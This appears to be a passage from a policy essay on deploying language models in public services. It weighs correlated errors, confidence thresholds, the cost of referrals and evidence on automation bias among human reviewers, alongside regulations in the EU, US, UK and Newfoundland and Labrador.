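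Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. If n is the number of cases, p the chance of an error in each and ρ (rho) the correlation between errors in any two cases, then:

variance of the number of errors = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from the average of 20. It is about 4 with no correlation, about 44 with a correlation of 0.1, and 140 with perfect correlation. A modest tendency to make the same mistake therefore makes very bad outcomes much more likely, even though the average error rate hasn't changed.

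A tribunal that can deal with 20 extra appeals may not cope with 1,000, and people who wait a year for their appeals suffer further harm. Once someone notices that an office has given many people the same wrong answer, the office can trace them only if it kept records. None of the agencies that Blank and Osofsky interviewed published an archive of its tool's past answers, so users would have found it hard to prove what a tool had told them.

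Human errors can be correlated too. The Navy gave Richmond the repealed rule in 1986 and again in 1987, and its outdated form would have misled anyone else who received it. Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so their errors may not be perfectly correlated. The contrast between clerks and machines is real, but it depends on how much each group of cases relies on a single source.

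Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how large a repeated mistake can become. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used the scheme to claim back welfare payments, relying on an automated calculation rather than a language model. The calculation spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. She therefore seemed to have hidden income while on benefits, and had to find old payslips to show otherwise.

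Under Robodebt, the same error could affect anyone with an uneven income. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this. Robodebt is not evidence of how often language models are wrong, and much of the blame lies with officials who continued the scheme despite doubts about its legality. But a clerk working through files by hand could not have made the same mistake so many times.

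### How sure should a system be?

The harm from a wrong answer depends on the question, so the confidence an office requires should depend on it too. Let B be the value of a right answer, C the cost of a wrong one and p the chance that the answer is right. Count referring the person to a member of staff as zero. Answering then has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive when:

p > C / (B + C)

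If the harm from a wrong answer (C) is nine times the benefit of a right one (B), the system should answer only when its confidence exceeds 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose including confidence targets in test questions, based on the same arithmetic. A public office, however, has to estimate B and C for real people. The table gives three invented examples.

| Question | Value of a right answer (B) | Cost of a wrong answer (C) | Answer only above |
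|---|---|---|---|
| When is the office open? | 10 minutes saved on a call | 40 minutes lost on a wasted trip | 80% |
| How long do I have to appeal about a benefit? | £5 of the claimant's time | £100 | 95.2% |
| How long do I have to appeal against deportation? | 1 unit | 999 units or more | 99.9% or more |

The £100 average assumes that one in ten misled claimants misses the deadline, and that each of those who miss it loses a 50% chance of winning £2,000. A claimant who checks her decision letter loses nothing. A clear warning can therefore lower C, but not to zero, because some people will trust the answer anyway.

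In the deportation case, the exact figure hardly matters, because a wrong answer could separate someone from their family or send them into danger, and nobody can sensibly weigh that harm against a saved phone call. An office would also need about 3,000 suitable test questions without an error to be reasonably sure that the system's error rate was below 0.1%. Until the office has such evidence, the system should refer the person to someone qualified to help.

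A high average accuracy doesn't show that a system is above the threshold for a particular question. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time overall might be right 99% of the time on the four-fifths of questions that are routine and 54% of the time on the rest. A claimant who has just moved from Scotland and receives two benefits may well have a question in the second group, where the chatbot is wrong almost half the time. So even if the right threshold is 90%, GOV.UK Chat's published accuracy of 90% doesn't show which questions it should answer.

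The threshold also depends on whose losses the office counts. Suppose it saves £5 when a correct answer from the chatbot replaces a phone call, and loses £1 handling complaints when an answer is wrong. If it considers only its own budget, it should let the chatbot answer whenever confidence is above 1/6, or about 17%. The claimant asking about the benefit deadline needs 95%. Rules that leave the loss with the citizen make this gap possible. Full liability would close it in this example, but an office that paid for every error and gained nothing from correct answers would do best to give none. The court in Richmond's case was troubled by this risk of "less advice".

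### The cost of not answering

The calculation so far has left out the burden of being referred elsewhere, which is often heavy. Blank and Osofsky report that in 2021 IRS staff answered only 11% of the calls they received, and that callers who got through had waited 20 minutes on average. Some taxpayers hired companies to redial for them, which made it harder for everyone else to get through. Printed guidance, the alternative to calling, could run to hundreds of pages. For a person with a simple question and no accountant, the tax assistant may have been the only practical source of an answer.

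If a referral costs the person D in delay, worry and missed deadlines, the threshold falls:

p > (C − D) / (B + C)

With the same figures for the benefit deadline, a referral that costs the average claimant £40 lowers the threshold from 95% to 57%. An office with a poor phone service should therefore accept more risk from its chatbot than one whose staff answer promptly. The office can also reduce the cost of a referral by having the chatbot say "I don't know, but your decision letter gives the date" instead of giving the number of a helpline that nobody answers.

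Caution also harms people, and they are easy to overlook because someone who gives up after an hour on hold leaves little trace, while a wrong answer may leave a screenshot and lead to a news story. The majority in Richmond's case were right that losing free official information would most hurt people of limited means. That argument did not help Richmond, but it is a serious reason to offer a chatbot.

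Automation may also help people who never use it. ICAEW's *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* cites the British government's claim that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. If even a quarter of callers stopped phoning, staff would have more time for people with complicated cases. This argument depends on the government keeping its promise to leave its helplines open. If an office used the chatbot to justify cutting phone staff, people whom the chatbot referred to the helpline with difficult questions would find it harder to get help.

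People who answer the phone also make mistakes. Richmond lost his pension and the Idaho farmers lost their insurance because of human errors. When auditors tested the Medicare helpline in 2004, 61% of calls produced an accurate answer and 29% an inaccurate one. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the average call had a value of 0.61 − 9 × 0.29, or about −2, so callers would have been better off not calling. On the same assumption, the harm and good done by a chatbot with one wrong answer in ten would cancel out. An office that rejected that chatbot in favor of a helpline like Medicare's would be choosing the more harmful service, and it can't tell whether it is doing so unless it also measures how often its own staff are right.

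## Does review by an official prevent the harm?

Many offices have a language model write a draft and an official check it before anyone outside sees it. A false statement by the model then reaches the claimant only if the official misses it. Experiments give reason to doubt that officials will catch such statements, though not for every kind of task.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a draft letter gives a claimant 60 days to appeal, but the rule allows only 30. To correct it, a caseworker needs time to look up the rule and access to the current regulations. He must know enough to recognize that a similar page about another benefit doesn't apply. He also needs the authority to change the draft and a reason to check the deadline, since the letter looks like all the others. If any of these is missing, the error is likely to get through. The prosecution lawyer who let two nonexistent cases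 through in the Romanian extradition appeals presumably had the knowledge and the databases, but did not check properly.

Offices adopt these tools to save time, so time for checking is often the first thing they cut. If a letter takes 20 minutes to write by hand, and a model's draft takes 2 minutes to produce and 10 to check, the office saves 8 minutes. If a manager has promised to save 18 minutes, officials have no time to check the draft.

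Some output is also much harder to check than a deadline, which a caseworker can compare with one page of the regulations. To confirm that a summary of a 200-page file omits nothing important, he has to read the whole file, which leaves little need for the summary. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify.

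An official's formal authority to depart from a model's recommendation can be weak in practice. Agreeing is less work if the official must explain every departure in writing but never has to explain agreement.

### Why fewer errors can lead to less checking

The number of errors that get past a reviewer is:

errors that get through = errors in the drafts × (1 − share caught)

If a model makes 2 errors in 100 drafts and the reviewer catches half, one error gets through. If the office buys a better model, which makes 1.5 errors in 100 drafts, and the reviewer still catches half, 0.75 get through. But if he comes to trust the model and catches only a third, 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 error gets through, the same as before. If he catches only a quarter, 1.125 get through, which is more than before.

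Offices with careful reviewers have the most to lose if reviewers check less carefully as the model improves. Suppose the model makes 2 errors per 100 outputs and the reviewer catches 90% of them, so that 0.2 get through. If the model improves to 1 error per 100, he must still catch at least 80% to let through no more errors than before. If he caught only half the errors at first, no more would get through after the improvement even if he stopped checking.

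It is hard to stay attentive when errors are rare. A caseworker who checks 20 drafts a day will encounter an error about every two and a half working days if 2 drafts in 100 contain one. If the rate is 2 in 1,000 and he catches half, he will find one about every ten weeks. At 10 minutes a draft, that takes about 167 hours of checking. This is a poor use of his time for benefit deadlines, where a wrong answer costs the average claimant perhaps £100, and he may well be right to check less. The same amount of checking could still be worthwhile for deportation cases.

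Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead an official to act on wrong advice, such as a false deadline, or to overlook something the system didn't flag, such as a medical letter missing from a summary. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more such errors when the automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

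Wrong suggestions from an AI can greatly reduce the accuracy of even very experienced reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

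Experience helped, but the best readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so we can't tell from the study how much that run of successes contributed to the errors. The suggestions were also only ratings on a standard scale, with no text to persuade readers.

Fluent text may make errors harder for an official to catch, because a model's errors seldom come with the clumsy wording that prompts a second look at a colleague's draft. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but reports finding no study that tested it directly.

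### People checking what a language model wrote

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

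Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The course did not fully protect the doctors from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show that flawed advice left the doctors worse off than working alone.

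In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each before seeing any advice. The doctors then saw answers from a system that retrieves and cites medical texts, judged whether each citation supported the system's answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

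Doctors gave up correct answers more often when they thought a citation supported the system's wrong one. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the system was wrong. The doctor kept the correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A benefits office that asks its staff to check the linked guidance should take this seriously, because these doctors had looked at the sources and many still gave up a correct answer.

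The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random. A doctor already persuaded by the answer may have read the citation more generously. Chanda and colleagues also stress that the doctors did not simply defer to the system, since overall they resisted its wrong advice 64.6% of the time. But the doctors had first committed to an answer of their own. A caseworker who sees only a finished draft has no such answer to compare it with and might resist wrong advice less often.

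Some aids help reviewers decide where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each case, produced by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but a false statement that all the models share would presumably be rated green, giving the reviewer even less reason to check it.

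Prompts that ask people to think harder have a less certain effect. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in AI-written plans and drafts, with different kinds of prompt to make them reflect. Those given a prompt about assumptions missed errors least often and those given a "what if" prompt missed them most often, which was the only statistically significant difference in missed errors between the groups. An office that adds a "have you checked this?" box to its forms can't assume that the box will help people catch errors.

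Reviewers who miss some of a model's errors may still do better than staff without a model. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot for caseworkers who help people with public benefits, which was tested in a randomized trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, and most of all on the hardest cases, though use tended to decline during the pilot. Staff also make many errors without a model. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites an estimate that 44% of refusals of SNAP, the American food aid programme, are incorrect.

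### Studies that found little or no automation bias

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In the first, 605 people received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

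The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from the algorithm or the expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

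These are large experiments on relevant decisions, but they measure whether people trust an algorithm more than an expert. A caseworker who accepts all advice from both would show no automation bias by this test, but would still send out a wrong deadline if the algorithm supplied one.

*‘Just like I thought’*, a 2023 experiment with Dutch police officers, found that they followed a mock predictive policing system's recommendations when these matched their own intuition, rather than blindly. Explanations made no difference to their trust. Reviewers like these would catch a recommendation that surprised them but pass a false one that fitted their expectations, as the invented football match may have done for the police in Birmingham. They would also pass a false appeal limit of 60 days, because it would not surprise them.

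The setting of an experiment also affects its result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine had paid online workers to do tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. Where experts did tasks close to their real work, the evidence was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the advice properly. If so, laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for a conscientious official, but not for one who has too little time to check each draft.

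Training may help too. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely to accept or reject the algorithm's advice too readily. They volunteered for the study and differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference.

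Two trials studied people doing their actual jobs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' clinical notes written with and without help from a chatbot. A classification program could hardly tell them apart, so the doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's text wholesale, but the comparison doesn't show how many errors they would have caught. In *Better Together?*, a randomized trial, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child protection workers an algorithm's assessment while they decided which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and discussion notes suggest that the tool shifted the workers' attention to information that complemented it. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

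That result is the best reason to keep people in the process, but the algorithm gave only an assessment, so the workers still had to read the report and decide. A model that drafts the whole decision, with reasons and references, leaves an official with less to do and fewer chances to notice a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable, and an office has some control over all three.

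### How civil servants use these tools

In June 2026 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026). The study covers eight administrations, including the cities of Copenhagen and Helsinki, Italy's social security institute and Norway's welfare administration, and draws on 31 interviews with public servants and experts between March and November 2025. Staff mainly use generative AI to draft emails and briefs, summarize documents and navigate long ones. Norway's welfare administration is testing it for caseworkers' letters and summaries of regulations, which could easily include a wrong deadline.

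The interviewees described the output as something to interpret and validate, and an IT specialist said the office tells citizens that humans always review it. But they also worried about losing touch with how the work is done. One data scientist reported being "very dependent on it, more so than I'd like to admit". If staff lose the knowledge they need to recognize a wrong answer, review will become weaker even if the procedure stays the same. These accounts are self-reported, and most of the interviewees worked on AI projects, which probably makes them more aware of the risks than the average official.

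Much of the use is unofficial. In a survey by the same research centre in early 2024, 30% of public managers said they used ChatGPT or similar tools at work, and another 44% planned to. Staff in the later study often found the approved tools less capable than commercial ones and switched between the two. Some offices had no approved tool, and rules on commercial tools were often missing or unclear. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of British public-sector professionals that also found widespread use and little guidance.

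When staff use a model unofficially, the reviewer may not know that it wrote the draft. A manager who receives a briefing from an experienced colleague will reasonably assume that the colleague has read the studies it cites. If the colleague generated the reference list on a personal account and says nothing, the manager has no special reason to look the studies up. A ban could make this worse if staff keep using models but stop mentioning it. Mikalef and colleagues report that restrictions on official tools can push some users towards commercial ones.

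### What the rules require

| Rule | Main requirement | Whom it binds | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Competent people who can override a high-risk system | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems | None yet, because the duties don't apply until December 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Testing, trained staff, human oversight and a route to appeal for high-impact uses | Federal agencies | No trial of its effect on errors |
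| UK AI Playbook | Meaningful human control at the right stages | Guidance for government bodies, with no penalties of its own | No trial of its effect on errors |
| Newfoundland and Labrador's policy and contract terms | Checking and noting AI output, and disclosure by suppliers | Departments, their staff and contractors | False citations appeared despite the policy; the contract terms are too new to judge |

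The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these to name automation bias. Its Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and disregard or reverse their output. Under Article 26, an organization that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. These duties would not normally cover an enquiry chatbot or a tool that finds references for a policy paper.

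The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act covers reviewers' knowledge and authority well but includes little about how much time they should have. Awareness alone may not be enough either, given how the trained doctors in Pakistan performed.

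In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, train their operators, provide human oversight and offer those affected a way to appeal. The memorandum doesn't bind the states, which decide most food aid claims. Under an executive order of July 2025, agencies should buy only language models that are truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. This is close to asking for models that decline to answer when unsure, but a contract can't give a model the ability to detect its own errors.

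Britain's *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) includes meaningful human control among its ten principles. It acknowledges that staff can't check a chatbot's answers in real time, and asks for thorough testing beforehand and regular checks afterwards. This is more realistic than promising that a person will review everything. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has more force. It treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and gives people safeguards when such a decision significantly affects them, including the right to contest it. An official who approves drafts without reading them may therefore not count as a reviewer in law.

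Newfoundland and Labrador introduced rules on AI use both before and after false citations became public. Since April 2025, the province's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) has required anyone working for a department, including consultants, to check AI output for accuracy before using it and to note that they have used it. Staff who break the policy can face discipline. Five months later, Radio-Canada reported false citations in the province's new education plan. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* reports that the plan's lead authors said the errors had probably been introduced within government, after they submitted their draft.

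There was also a gap in the contract for Deloitte's health workforce plan, which cost Newfoundland and Labrador about C$1.6 million. The Canadian Press obtained the 2023 contract and found that it contained nothing about AI (*Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI*, 2026). The province changed its contract templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after the story broke, and its submission forms on 15 January 2026. Bidders must now declare every intended or potential use of AI, and the province can audit that use, refuse it or have it switched off. Alberta asks suppliers to document their use of AI, while Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia have no such provisions.

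Disclosure gives a reviewer a reason to look for false references, which reviewers often lack. The reviewer still has to find them, and disclosure may soon be of little use if nearly every supplier ticks "yes". Tom Cooper, a business professor at Memorial University, told The Canadian Press that governments should assume consultants use AI anyway. The province would then have to check references in every report, whatever the supplier answers on the form.

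None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or requires an office to measure the share they do catch. Airport security services measure how often screeners spot weapons by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. An office could plant 50 known errors in its drafts, count how many its reviewers correct, and remove the rest before anything goes out. If they corrected 25, the share of such errors they catch in general would probably lie between 36% and 64%. Reviewers who know that some drafts contain planted errors would also have a reason to keep looking.
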